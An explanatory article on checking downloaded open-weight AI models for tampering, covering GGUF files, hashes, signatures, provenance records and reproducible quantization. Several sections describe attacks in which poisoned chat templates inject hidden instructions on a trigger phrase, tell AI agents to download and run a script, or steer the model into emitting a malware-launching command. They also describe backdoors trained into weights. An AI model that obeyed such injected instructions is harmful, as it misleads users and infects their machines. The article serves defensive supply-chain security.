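# Checking a downloaded AI model for tampering when the original file is missing

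## What a downloaded model file contains and what can be compared

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download and run on their own computer. Its developer publishes the weights, also called parameters, which are the billions of numbers that determine what the neural network computes. Instead of the developer's own files, many people run a copy that a stranger has trained further on new data, compressed to fit on a laptop, and uploaded to a public library such as Hugging Face, the largest of these sites. The stranger's upload is usually the only copy of that version, so users can't compare it with a clean copy to check whether the stranger, or anyone earlier in the chain, added something harmful.

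The suspect model is the downloaded model being checked for tampering, and a reference is anything trusted that the user can compare it with. How much the user can find out depends on which reference they have and which part of the download somebody tampered with.

### How the file reached the user

The chain usually starts with a company such as Alibaba or Meta, which trains a model from scratch and releases it at full precision, typically 16 bits per weight. Someone else then fine-tunes it by continuing its training on new data, which changes some or all of the weights. For example, a hospital's programmer might fine-tune a general chat model on ten thousand discharge letters so that it drafts new ones in the hospital's style. Other people merge two fine-tuned models by averaging their weights.

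A suspect model's ancestor, often called its base model, is the earlier model from which it descends. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of who builds on whose models, counts a model as derived only if it reuses another model's weights, not just its architecture or code. The same definition suits tampering checks, because a user can subtract one model's weights from another's only if the second model was derived from the first. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces descent among about two million models on Hugging Face and finds many generations of derivatives.

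The last step before a model reaches the user is usually quantization, which rewrites the weights with fewer bits so that the model can run on a smaller machine. Liu and Tsai (2026) describe the common method in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*. The quantizing program divides the weights into small blocks. It stores a scale for each block and a small whole number, called the code, for each weight. To run the model, the software multiplies each code by its block's scale to get an approximate weight. With a scale of 0.02, weights of 0.031 and 0.049 both get the code 2 and come back as 0.04, so nobody can recover the original weights from the quantized file. Quantization shrinks a model with nine billion weights from 18 gigabytes to about 5.

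The person who quantizes a model is usually neither its developer nor its fine-tuner. Developers of large models typically publish full-precision weights and leave volunteers to make the quantized files that people run, as Fogel, Cohen and colleagues describe in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026). Casper, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that a model modified in many stages is more prone to a single person planting harmful behaviour, and that it is harder afterwards to work out who is accountable.

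### What is in the file

The volunteers mostly use GGUF, a format that stores everything needed to run a model in one file. In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files in roughly 180,000 repositories (project pages with their files) on Hugging Face. About nine in ten quantized models there used GGUF.

The format's specification, Debian's *gguf.md*, fixes the order of the contents. The file starts with a short header, followed by the metadata, which is a list of named entries. Next is a table with the name, shape and position of every tensor (a block of weights, usually a matrix). The weights come last, after some padding, and make up nearly all of the file's size.

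The metadata includes the tokenizer, which is the vocabulary and rules that cut text into the pieces the model reads. It also includes the chat template, a small program that runs before every reply and turns the conversation so far into the exact text that goes into the model. Other entries are only descriptive. They give the model's name, its author, the purpose of the fine-tuning, and the name of whoever quantized it. Whoever makes the file types these in as free text, so an uploader can name a famous company as the author.

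Models in other formats come as a folder rather than one file, with the weights, tokenizer, template and configuration stored separately. Some folders also contain Python code needed to load the model. Many older weight files use pickle, a Python storage format that can run arbitrary code when a program opens the file. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* therefore tells users to load such files only from people they trust.

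### Where the tampering can sit

Most of the attacks on Hugging Face users that came to light in 2026 abused the code around the weights, not the weights themselves. In May a fake copy of an OpenAI release reached the site's trending list and passed 200,000 downloads. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) traced the harm to a loader script, stored beside the model, that downloaded password-stealing software. A campaign that began in September relied on trust_remote_code, a setting users turn on to let a repository's own Python code run. Antipov's *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (2026) reports 31 repositories and more than 32,000 downloads. The most popular repository contained no neural network, only a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner.

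In November an attacker used three parts of the same download, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026): a configuration file that pointed to malicious Python code, pickle weight files with the same payload, and a chat template designed to break out of the restricted environment where templates run.

A user can guard against all of this without a reference file, by reading the code or refusing to run any. Refusing only helps if the software enforces it. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) describes flaws in a popular Hugging Face library that let a repository's code run even though the user had not allowed it. A new version fixed the flaws in May. Scanners can also miss malicious code. ReversingLabs found malicious pickle files broken in a way that kept Hugging Face's scanning tool from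 examining them properly.

A chat template is a subtler target because it can do harm without running malicious code on the user's machine. Fogel and colleagues altered the templates of eighteen models, leaving the weights unchanged, so that a particular phrase in the user's message made the template add a hidden instruction to the model's input. This is a backdoor, meaning planted behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input, called the trigger, appears. When asked for the capital of Australia, one of the models answered Canberra without the trigger phrase and Sydney with it. Across the eighteen models, the trigger reduced accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15% on average. Accuracy showed no measurable drop when the trigger was absent.

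Hugging Face's scanners did not flag the poisoned files. When the researchers reported the problem, Hugging Face replied that it did not consider this a vulnerability in its system. The developers of LM Studio, a program for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for reviewing what they download.

A template is ordinary text, so users can extract it from the file and compare it line by line with the one the developer published. An inserted condition will show up as an unexpected addition, but so will every legitimate customisation, which Fogel and colleagues consider the main drawback of the method. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* warns that an attacker can make a repository display a clean template online while the download contains a different one, so users should take the template from the downloaded file and not from the website.

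Somebody can also tamper with a model by hiding malware or other data in the model file, or in the low-order bits of the weights, where it does not alter the model's answers. The model only stores this data, so something else has to extract it and run it.

A fine-tuner can also train a backdoor into the weights themselves. For example, a coding assistant could write sound programs until a prompt mentions a certain company, then leave a security hole in every program it writes afterwards. The file would have the right size and structure, with no suspicious code or extra bytes. The planted behaviour would consist of slightly different numbers among billions of others, so the lack of an original to compare against matters most for this kind of tampering.

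### The scan of November 2026

Model file containers can be inspected at large scale. In the widest search for malicious model files so far, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November, according to Düzgün's *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026). *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of these were GGUF repositories. The scanner also parsed 572,184 chat templates without running them, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

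The scan found five malicious models from two accounts, with 2,428 total downloads by the following day. The "victims" in the headline are downloads, and one person can download a file several times. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) points out that nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected.

Two of the five came from an account named Mir2k and made up 1,946 of the downloads. Each file carried a Windows program for remote control and password theft, placed after the last tensor. Software such as LM Studio reads only the stretches of a GGUF file that the tensor table points to, so the extra program changed nothing about how the model loaded or answered. (This hiding place does not exist in safetensors, a rival format for weights, because its loader rejects any file that the declared tensors do not fill exactly.)

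Nothing reads the hidden program, so nothing starts it automatically, and Mir2k used the chat template to get users to run it. Mir2k uploaded the models on 22 and 24 November with clean templates. On 26 November, the account replaced these with templates that told the model to begin every answer with a certain command. A user who copied and ran that command would unpack and start the hidden program. Someone who downloaded a model and read its template carefully on 25 November would have found nothing wrong, even though the malware was already on their disk.

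The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small model with no program hidden in the files. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the model's template inserted a fake system instruction that told any AI agent with access to a command line to download a script and run it.

Hugging Face has since disabled all five repositories, which its own checks had not caught. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* states that the company scans every file for malware whenever someone changes a repository. But KIberblick, citing Hugging Face's documentation, reports that the company scans only files under 2 gigabytes, and many quantized language models are larger than that.

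Five repositories among 226,310 is about one in 45,000, but the scan examined only the structure of the files and the text of the templates, so this figure covers only the surplus bytes and poisoned templates that the scanner recognised. Fogel and colleagues list several ways to disguise a template's trigger condition from a scanner that searches for patterns. The scan did not check for changed weights, so its result would have been the same whether Hugging Face hosted no models with a backdoor trained into them or several thousand.

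The same goes for the repair tool that Malspark released with the findings. It rebuilds the GGUF file without the surplus bytes and the bad template, but copies the weights unchanged. If Mir2k had also trained a backdoor into the weights, the rebuilt file would still contain it.

### What the user has to compare with

The simplest comparison uses a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's bytes and that changes if any bit of the file changes. After Hugging Face had disabled the five repositories, KIberblick looked up a timdedid model that was still available on Ollama, another model library. Without downloading the model, KIberblick compared the hash listed on Ollama with the hash of the known malicious file. The two matched, which showed that Ollama was offering the same file.

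Comparing hashes shows only whether two files are identical. If they differ, the hashes don't show how much or why, because correcting a spelling mistake in the metadata changes the hash as completely as replacing the weights does. A match with a file that nobody has examined doesn't show that either copy is safe, since both could contain the same tampering.

For weights that have legitimately changed, the natural comparison is subtraction. The weight difference, written ΔW, is the suspect's weights minus the ancestor's, matrix by matrix:

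ΔW = W(suspect) − W(ancestor)

If a weight is 0.50 in the ancestor and 0.52 in the suspect, the corresponding entry of ΔW is 0.02. Quantization can also produce nonzero entries, even without any training. For example, if a weight of 0.031 in the ancestor becomes 0.04 after quantization, that entry of ΔW is 0.009.

Which of these comparisons is open to a user depends on the reference, and there are three situations.

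If a developer has published an official GGUF file and the user has a copy from a mirror site, the user can compare the two files' hashes to check whether they are identical. If the trusted original is a full-precision model and the suspect file is a stranger's quantized copy of it, the question is whether honest quantization of the original would have produced that file. The developer's signature on the full-precision weights cannot verify this, so the user has to repeat the quantization and compare the results. In both cases, a match shows that the copy is faithful but not that the original is trustworthy, because a faithful copy of a backdoored model has the backdoor too.

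More often the user has only an ancestor of the model, such as the developer's official release, and no clean copy of the fine-tuned version. Comparing hashes does not help in this case, because fine-tuning changes the weights even when nobody has tampered with them. The user can instead check what has changed since the ancestor and whether the changes fit the training the uploader describes. The user can often answer this exactly for the template and the tokenizer, but the weights require judgement and some idea of what an ordinary weight difference looks like. The user also has to confirm that the ancestor is the right one, because the uploader supplied the name in the metadata and it may be wrong.

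In the worst case, the user has nothing trusted to compare the model with. The uploader may name no ancestor or a false one, or the ancestor may itself come from an unknown account. The user can then only examine the model alone for signs that researchers have found in tampered models. The result is only probable, and such checks produce both false alarms and misses. A user with enough data and computing power can try to train a substitute reference model. Another option is to assume the model was tampered with and try to remove the tampering without first confirming that it exists.

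These situations overlap in the more popular of the two Mir2k files. Judging by its name, it was an "abliterated" version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, meaning that somebody had altered the model so that it would no longer refuse requests. A user could have found the surplus program without any reference, by checking where the last tensor ends. At least from 26 November on, they could also have found the inserted instruction by comparing the file's template with Alibaba's official one. But the weights would have differed from Alibaba's even if everyone in the chain had been honest, because abliteration changes them.

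## Checking signatures and records of how the model was made

The easiest check on a downloaded model is to confirm that it is the file its publisher released. The user pins one version, compares its hash with the one the publisher lists, and verifies the publisher's signature if there is one. This takes a few minutes and requires no knowledge of neural networks. A match rules out tampering by anyone between the publisher and the user, but not by the publisher.

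### Pinning a version and computing its hash

An uploader can replace the files in a Hugging Face repository at any time, and a program that downloads a model by name gets the latest ones. Each change creates a new revision with its own identifier, so a user who requests a specific revision keeps getting the same files. The site's download library has a separate folder for each revision and stores file contents under their hashes, according to Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system*.

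Pinning would have partly protected users from Mir2k, the account that added malicious chat templates to its models days after uploading them. Users who had pinned the earlier revision would have kept the clean template. They would also have kept the hidden Windows program, because a stored hash can't show whether the bytes were right in the first place (Nesbitt 2026, *Signing is for the bad days*).

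The expected hash has to come from somewhere the attacker doesn't control. If it is on the same page as the file, anyone who replaces the file can replace the hash too. A hash from the developer's website is better evidence, and so is one from a colleague who downloaded the model months ago.

Computing a hash means reading every byte of the file. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion weights. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) timed the standard SHA-256 hash on files of up to 140 gigabytes, the size of a 70-billion-weight model at 16 bits per weight. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1% to the download time, while hashing it afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes, because the machine had to read the whole file back from disk.

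Hashes can also help check a fine-tuned model if the fine-tuner changed only part of it. Gan and Ghodsi's software computes a hash for each layer as well as one for the whole model. If an uploader claims to have retrained only the last four layers, the hashes of the other layers should match the ancestor's at full precision, and any mismatch contradicts the claim. The comparison can't account for the changes to the four retrained layers, and it doesn't work for any layer after quantization.

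### How a model signature works

A user who relies on hashes alone needs a trustworthy source for the hash of every file. With signatures, the user needs only an authentic copy of each publisher's public key. The publisher releases this key and keeps a matching private key secret. Only the private key can produce signatures that pass a check against the public key, so the user can check everything the publisher signs.

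The main standard for models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. The signing program hashes each file in the model's folder, including the configuration and tokenizer, and lists the file names and hashes in a manifest. It then signs the manifest and writes the result to a separate signature file, leaving the model unchanged.

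Signing one list of all the files, called a manifest, is safer than signing each file separately. With separate signatures, an attacker could combine the weights from one release with the tokenizer from another, and every file would still pass the signature check. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), adds that a manifest lets users check only the files they need when a repository offers the same model in several formats.

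To verify a model, the user's program checks the signature on the manifest, then hashes the files on disk and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. If any hash doesn't match, the check fails. CoSAI recommends doing this right after the download and again just before loading the model, because someone could alter the files in between.

The user still has to know whose key it is. OMS accepts ordinary long-lived keys and company certificates, but its developers prefer Sigstore, a free signing service that replaces the long-lived key with a login. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains the steps:

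1. The signer, or the automated system that trained the model, logs in through an identity provider.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that ties a new key to that identity. It expires after about ten minutes.
3. The signer signs the manifest with the key.
4. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log that nobody can quietly edit.

The certificate has nearly always expired by the time a user checks it, so the user relies on the log or a separate timestamp to show that the signing happened within the certificate's ten-minute validity period. The publisher can also monitor the log for signatures made in its name that it doesn't recognise, such as those made by a rogue employee.

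IBM publishes the commands for checking its Granite models this way. The user tells the program to expect a signature from Granite.Preview@ibm.com, with the account confirmed by IBM's own login service. A signature from any other account fails, even if it is mathematically valid. Specifying the expected signer is the step a careless user is most likely to get wrong, and a program that accepted any valid signature would accept an attacker's too.

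When the signature check succeeds, the user knows that someone with access to the named account signed exactly these files. The user then doesn't have to trust the hub that hosted them, the mirror that copied them or the network that carried them.

A valid signature doesn't prove that the user has the right model. Kliukovkin points out that an attacker who controls the storage can substitute an older release from the same company, perhaps one with a known flaw, and its signature will verify. A different model from the same signer will also pass, so the user also has to check the model's name and version in the signed statement. An attacker can also delete the signature file, and only someone who knows that the publisher always signs its models will find its absence suspicious.

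Sigstore had a serious flaw until November 2026. *No, not RSA-2048*, by the security company Chainguard, reports that Sigstore's software accepted a degenerate public key under which one fixed signature verifies every message. This flaw and a weakness in how Sigstore handled timestamps let anyone who had stolen a single login token forge signatures indefinitely under a certificate that should have lasted ten minutes. Chainguard reported the problem on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day. The fixes included one for Sigstore's Python library, which the OMS signing tool builds on, so users should check signatures with up-to-date software.

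### A dishonest publisher's signature also verifies

If Mir2k had signed its models, it would have run the signing program on the finished files on 26 November, after adding the malicious templates. The manifest would have listed the correct hash of a file with a remote-control program inside, and the log would have shown that the account Mir2k signed it. The check would have succeeded for every user who ran it.

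The same applies to someone who trains a backdoor into a model while quantizing it. Liu and Tsai consider the suggestion that quantizers sign their own files, and reply that a cheating quantizer can validly sign a backdoored file. The signature shows where the file came from but doesn't connect the file to the developer's original weights.

CoSAI's guide treats a signature as a claim by an identifiable party. If the claim turns out to be false, users stop trusting that party. The risk of losing trust gives a company with a reputation a reason to be careful, but it is a weak deterrent to a stranger who can open a new account for free. It also doesn't protect people who downloaded the model before anyone discovered the fraud.

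### Who signs and who checks in 2026

Companies that release models under their own names sign them most consistently. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signed all versions of Granite 4.0 on Hugging Face, according to its *Granite 4 bets big on small models*, but its instructions still describe signing as experimental.

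NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them, and users check the signature against NVIDIA's certificate. NVIDIA illustrates its "Signed" badge with a copy of Llama 3.1, which Meta made. A valid signature on that copy shows that NVIDIA signed it, but users still have to trust NVIDIA to have obtained the right files from Meta. NVIDIA also tells users to download the certificate from NGC's own server. Someone who took over that server could replace the model, signature and certificate together, and only users who had saved the certificate earlier would notice.

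OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype at Kaggle, Google's library of models and datasets, that would extend signing to ordinary uploaders. Kaggle would automatically sign each upload with the uploader's account identity, check the signature itself and display the result. This would expose an account that pretends to be Meta, but an unknown account using its own name would get the same "signed" status as a famous one.

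Signature checking lags behind signing. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists the scans that protect Hugging Face's users, which do not include signature verification. Kliukovkin found in July 2026 that organisations running models on their own servers still had to set up verification by hand. He has proposed building it into KServe, a widely used system for serving models, with a strict mode that would stop a model from starting if the signature is missing or the checking program crashes.

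A home user who adopted the strict rule would have to give up most of what strangers upload. An unsigned fine-tune from an unfamiliar account gives the user nothing to verify. Even if the account signed it, the user learns only that the account's owner vouches for the file.

### Records of how the model was made

A signature on the finished files doesn't cover what happened before signing. CoSAI recommends signing a model when training ends as well as when it is published, because an insider could alter it in between. A provenance record goes further back and describes the inputs and process that produced the model.

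Such records commonly use in-toto, an open format for signed statements about software. An in-toto statement contains a list of files with their hashes and a claim about those files. OMS manifests already use this format, but only to record the hashes. In September 2025, when CoSAI published its guide, the OMS developers were planning to add signed claims about provenance in later versions.

Under SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), the claim for ordinary software should name the source code, its exact version, and the automated process that built the program from it. For a fine-tuned model, the equivalent claim would give the hashes of the ancestor model, the training data and the training script.

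The value of a signed record depends on who writes it. If the fine-tuner writes it, nobody else can alter it, but the user still has to trust the fine-tuner. SLSA's higher levels require the hosted build service to write and sign the record, and to keep the signing key out of reach of the fine-tuner's code. The user then has to trust the service instead. Nesbitt's *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (2026) describes a stronger arrangement at Debian, a version of Linux. Debian takes source code from vetted contributors and builds the programs on its own machines. A comparable model library would have to do the fine-tuning itself.

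In December 2024, attackers took over the automated release process of Ultralytics, the maker of a popular image-recognition package, and used it to publish malicious versions. Those versions carried valid provenance records because the approved process had built them. The attackers later uploaded more versions with a stolen access token, and these had no records. The difference helped people reconstruct the attack because, as Nesbitt explains, it let investigators tell the two groups apart. But a user who had required a valid record would still have installed the first malicious versions.

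A machine-learning bill of materials is a broader list of what went into a model. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* lists six areas it should cover: models, datasets, code, hardware, data processing and governance. Unlike the free-text description on a Hugging Face page, the bill of materials is machine-readable, so a company could automatically reject every model that lists a banned dataset. If it names a dataset without giving a hash, however, the uploader can change the data and keep the name. Even with hashes and a signature, the user has to trust that whoever compiled the list left nothing out.

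A draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, specifically addresses quantization. The draft comes from individual contributors and is not an adopted standard. Liu and Tsai report that its record contains the hashes of the source weights, the quantized file and the program that did the quantizing, along with the error allowed in each layer. The record ties the quantized copy to a particular original, which an ordinary signature on the copy doesn't do. But the person who quantized the model supplies the record, and could enter the hash of the official weights after quantizing different ones. A user would have to repeat the quantization to check which weights were used.

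### Records signed by hardware

Hardware attestation is meant to remove the need to trust the person running the process. Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory that even the machine's owner can't read or change. The processor hashes the program as it loads, then uses a key that the manufacturer built into the chip to sign a statement of what ran. If the program also hashes its inputs and outputs, the statement can tie a finished model to the training script, the ancestor and the dataset. The user then has to trust the manufacturer and the security of the chip's design. Someone also has to read the training script, since the chip will sign a statement even if the script is malicious.

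The difficulty with large models is that they are trained mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), outside the main processor's protected memory. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) describes a system designed around TDX Connect, an Intel technology that extends the protected area to attached GPUs. The prototype speeds up the hashing and checking of models on current hardware, but the paper's comparison of capabilities lists hardware attestation under future hardware.

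A related proposal, the Weight Custody Manifest from the company OPAQUE, would let a model's weights run only on approved hardware. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that the proposal's public demonstration used synthetic evidence and no real chips. Restricting where a model runs also would not show how it was trained.

### Replaying parts of the training

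A user who doesn't want to trust a manufacturer or a cloud company could ask the trainer for evidence that others can recompute. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to produce such evidence in *Proof-of-Learning*. The trainer saves a checkpoint, a full copy of the weights, every *k* training steps. The trainer also records which examples went into each step, in what order, and with what settings.

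A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the next *k* steps with the recorded data, and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint. The segment passes if

‖W′(t+k) − W(t+k)‖ ≤ δ

W(t+k) stands for the weights the trainer saved, W′(t+k) for the weights the verifier got from the replay, and the bars for the distance between them. The tolerance δ allows for small differences between computers. If the trainer secretly used other data in that segment, the distance should be greater than δ.

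Storing a hundred full-precision checkpoints of a nine-billion-weight model takes 1.8 terabytes. Replaying the training accurately also requires the running averages that the training program keeps for every weight. With Adam, the most common training method, these can add 72 gigabytes to each checkpoint.

To save computing time, the verifier replays only some of the segments. Choosing them at random will probably miss a brief intervention. If a trainer misreported one of a thousand segments and the verifier replays fifty at random, the chance of catching it is 5%. Jia and colleagues instead chose the segments in which the weights changed most, because they reasoned that a forger would need large jumps to connect invented checkpoints.

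Proof-of-learning was meant to let trainers prove that they had trained a model and not stolen it. Its inventors argued that forging the evidence would take as much computation as training. Zhang, Liu and colleagues refuted this in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022). They started from a finished model and adjusted training examples until the examples appeared to produce the checkpoints they wanted, which took much less computation than real training. Fang, Jia and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the original proposal, found forgeries that took less computation and still worked when the verifier's settings changed. They concluded in *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023) that nobody could make the method provably secure without a better theory of how neural networks learn.

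The most worrying result for tampering checks comes from *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2022), a paper on deleting people's data from models. It showed that different datasets can lead to the same weights, to within the error a verifier would have to tolerate. A trainer could therefore use one set of examples and record another, so a replay that passes does not prove that the listed data were used. The paper did not study backdoors, and hiding a backdoor's training data this way might be harder than hiding an ordinary example.

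Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) addressed some of these forgeries in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. Under their protocol, the trainer must commit in advance to the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data, so that a forger can't choose a convenient one. The verifier also runs each checkpoint on the data listed for the preceding segment of training. A model does unusually well on examples it has just seen, and the verifier looks for this advantage, which fades as training continues. This check takes much less computation than replaying the training.

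In experiments, the combined checks caught every attack then known from the proof-of-learning literature. They are better at catching data that was listed but never used in training than data that was used but left off the list. A few hundred unlisted examples among millions may be enough to plant a backdoor, and they would barely change the model's temporary improvement on the listed examples.

### Why the same training gives different weights

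The tolerance δ is needed because two computers running the same training often get different weights. Computers round after every operation, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, if a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

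A GPU splits long sums among thousands of small processors. Different GPU models split them differently, and on some operations even a single GPU adds the parts in whatever order they finish, so the totals can differ slightly. Each training step starts from the weights that the last one produced, so these differences carry forward and can grow. A verifier whose hardware differs from the trainer's has to accept some mismatch, and an attacker can hide a change within it.

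*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to remove the mismatch. The trainer and the verifier both calculate at higher precision than the model needs and round the intermediate results, which erases most of the discrepancies. Rounding fails when a value lies almost exactly halfway between two permitted numbers. For example, if one GPU gets 0.2499 and another gets 0.2501, rounding to one decimal place gives 0.2 and 0.3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded such values, and the verifier rounds them the same way.

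With this method, three types of NVIDIA GPU produced exactly the same weights, both when training from scratch and when fine-tuning. The tolerance fell to zero, so any difference became evidence of a fault or cheating. If the trainer and an auditor disagree about the final weights, they compare hashes of their checkpoints to find the first step at which they diverged. For a thousand steps, this takes about ten comparisons. The larger of the two models tested was GPT-2, which has 117 million weights, about 1/77 as many as a nine-billion-weight model. The extra precision also slows training, and the trainer has to store the rounding record.

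*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of mathematical operations that always adds numbers in the same order, whatever the hardware. A customer can then give the same training job to several companies and compare the results. If the results differ, a dispute procedure narrows the disagreement down to a single operation, which a referee with little computing power can repeat. The customer gets the correct result as long as at least one of the companies is honest.

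Repeating the training could be practical for a short fine-tune with a published recipe, because it might take only hours. But the recipe has to include the training data. A hospital that fine-tuned a model on its discharge letters, for example, can't give those letters to everyone who wants to check the result.

A verifier can check a cryptographic proof of training without seeing the data, but these proofs are still very slow to produce. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) needed about 15 minutes per training step for an image model with ten million weights. At that speed, the proof for a run of 10,000 steps would take more than three months.

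### What the records leave out

All of these methods depend on material that only the trainer can save, and only during training. Nobody can recover the order of the data or the intermediate checkpoints from the finished weights. For the many models whose makers kept no records, a user can at best infer part of the history from the weights, such as which earlier model it was derived from.

A complete record also doesn't show that the training data were harmless. Suppose a fine-tuner unknowingly downloads a public dataset in which someone has planted a few hundred examples that teach a backdoor. The fine-tuner hashes the dataset, trains on protected hardware, saves every checkpoint and signs the result. Each hash will match and each replay will reproduce the saved weights exactly, even though the model has a backdoor. If somebody later finds the planted examples, they can use the records to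 identify every model trained on that dataset.

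## Rebuilding a quantized copy from its source

A hash or signature for the full-precision weights can't verify a quantized copy, because the copy's bytes are different. But quantization is a calculation, so anyone who has the original weights can repeat it. If the result matches the downloaded file bit for bit, whoever quantized the model didn't tamper with the weights at that step.

Software developers already check ordinary programs this way, a practice called reproducible builds. Someone recompiles the program from its source code and compares the result with the version people download. Liu and Tsai note that more than 96% of Debian's packages come out identical when its testers build them twice under deliberately varied conditions. Liu and Tsai measure how far quantized models are from that standard.

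### The inputs that determine the bytes

The most popular GGUF formats store weights in blocks of 256, divided into smaller groups that each have their own scale. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) describes how the quantizing program chooses each scale. The program starts with a simple estimate, tries slightly different values, and keeps the one that reproduces the original weights with the least error. When two candidates are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference during the search can change which one is chosen, and therefore the codes stored for the group.

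To get the same bytes, a rebuilder has to fix six things:

- the full-precision source weights
- the recipe, meaning the number format used for each tensor
- the calibration file, if there is one, which records how much each weight matters when the model processes sample text
- the release of the quantizing program, usually llama.cpp
- the settings of the compiler that turned that program's source code into a runnable program
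- the type of processor it ran on

The quantization recipe is easy to overlook because every file's label seems to specify it. A label such as Q4_K_M means roughly four bits per weight, but an uploader can store some tensors more precisely and keep the label. The Kaitchup, a newsletter about running models on a budget, reports that the most interesting GGUF files increasingly mix formats this way.

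Floating-point contraction is the compiler setting that matters most. Many processors can multiply two numbers and add a third in a single operation, which rounds once instead of twice. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51. If it rounds after multiplying, it gets 1.51 − 1.51 = 0. If it rounds only at the end, it gets 1.5129 − 1.51 = 0.0029. Contraction lets the compiler use the single operation, and compilers for different processors have different defaults.

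Liu and Tsai tested the effect by quantizing one model on an Apple computer with an Arm processor and on a Linux computer with an x86 processor. Each machine produced the same bytes on repeated runs, but with default settings the two machines' outputs differed in three of the four formats tested. Turning contraction off made the outputs match in all four formats and had no measurable effect on how well the model predicted text. By September 2026, the llama.cpp developers had not adopted a proposal to turn it off by default.

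### How many popular files a stranger can rebuild

In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined one representative file from each of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, excluding two repositories that contained no GGUF weights. None of the 198 files had everything needed for a rebuild recorded in its metadata and repository description. Nineteen descriptions listed the llama.cpp release, but none listed the compiler, its contraction setting or the processor. GGUF has no standard field for this information, so no file could have passed the check on its metadata alone.

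The source material was easier to find. The source weights and any calibration file were publicly available for 148 of the 198 repositories. This count may be too high because it treats the declared base model's weights as the source weights. For a fine-tuned model, those are the weights from before fine-tuning, and quantizing them would produce a different file. The count falls to 111 if the repository itself must include a full-precision GGUF file.

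If the settings weren't recorded, a rebuilder can still guess them and check whether the hashes match. Liu and Tsai tried this with four repositories from bartowski, an uploader who discloses more than most. The repositories held versions of Alibaba's Qwen models with 0.8 to 7 billion weights. Each included a full-precision file and a calibration file, and named the llama.cpp release. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild a four-bit and an eight-bit file from each repository, eight files in total.

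The disclosed information alone reproduced one of the eight files. Adding the recipe and the contraction setting, neither of which the descriptions gave, reproduced seven bit for bit on the x86 machine and five on the Arm machine. The recipe can be recovered from a GGUF file's tensor table, which lists the format of every tensor. For the smallest model, bartowski had published 23 quantized versions. The disclosed information alone reproduced none of them, and adding the recipe reproduced all 23 on x86.

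The four-bit version of the largest model failed on both machines. An older release of llama.cpp had produced it, and that release tailors its quantizing code to the processor of the computer that compiles it. None of the six configurations that Liu and Tsai tried matched more than 170 of the file's 339 tensors. On the Arm machine, two eight-bit files also failed because of a single tensor containing blocks of zeros. The two types of processor store different codes for such a block. Both codes decode to zero, so the difference is harmless, but it changes the hash.

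These comparisons covered only the tensors. Liu and Tsai left out the metadata because the quantizing program stores in it the calibration file's path on the uploader's computer. A user still has to compare the chat template and tokenizer separately.

The full-precision files in the trial also came from bartowski, so a match shows only that bartowski quantized those files honestly. To connect a quantized copy to the developer's release, the rebuilder must also repeat the earlier conversion to GGUF. Liu and Tsai did this for one additional repository and exactly reproduced bartowski's full-precision file from the official Qwen weights.

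The researchers could not reproduce the published calibration file, even though they ran the smallest model on the same sample text with the stated release of the software. All 186 entries in the new file covered the same amount of text as the published ones, but every importance value differed, typically by about 0.006%. These differences changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors when the researchers quantized it with their own calibration file.

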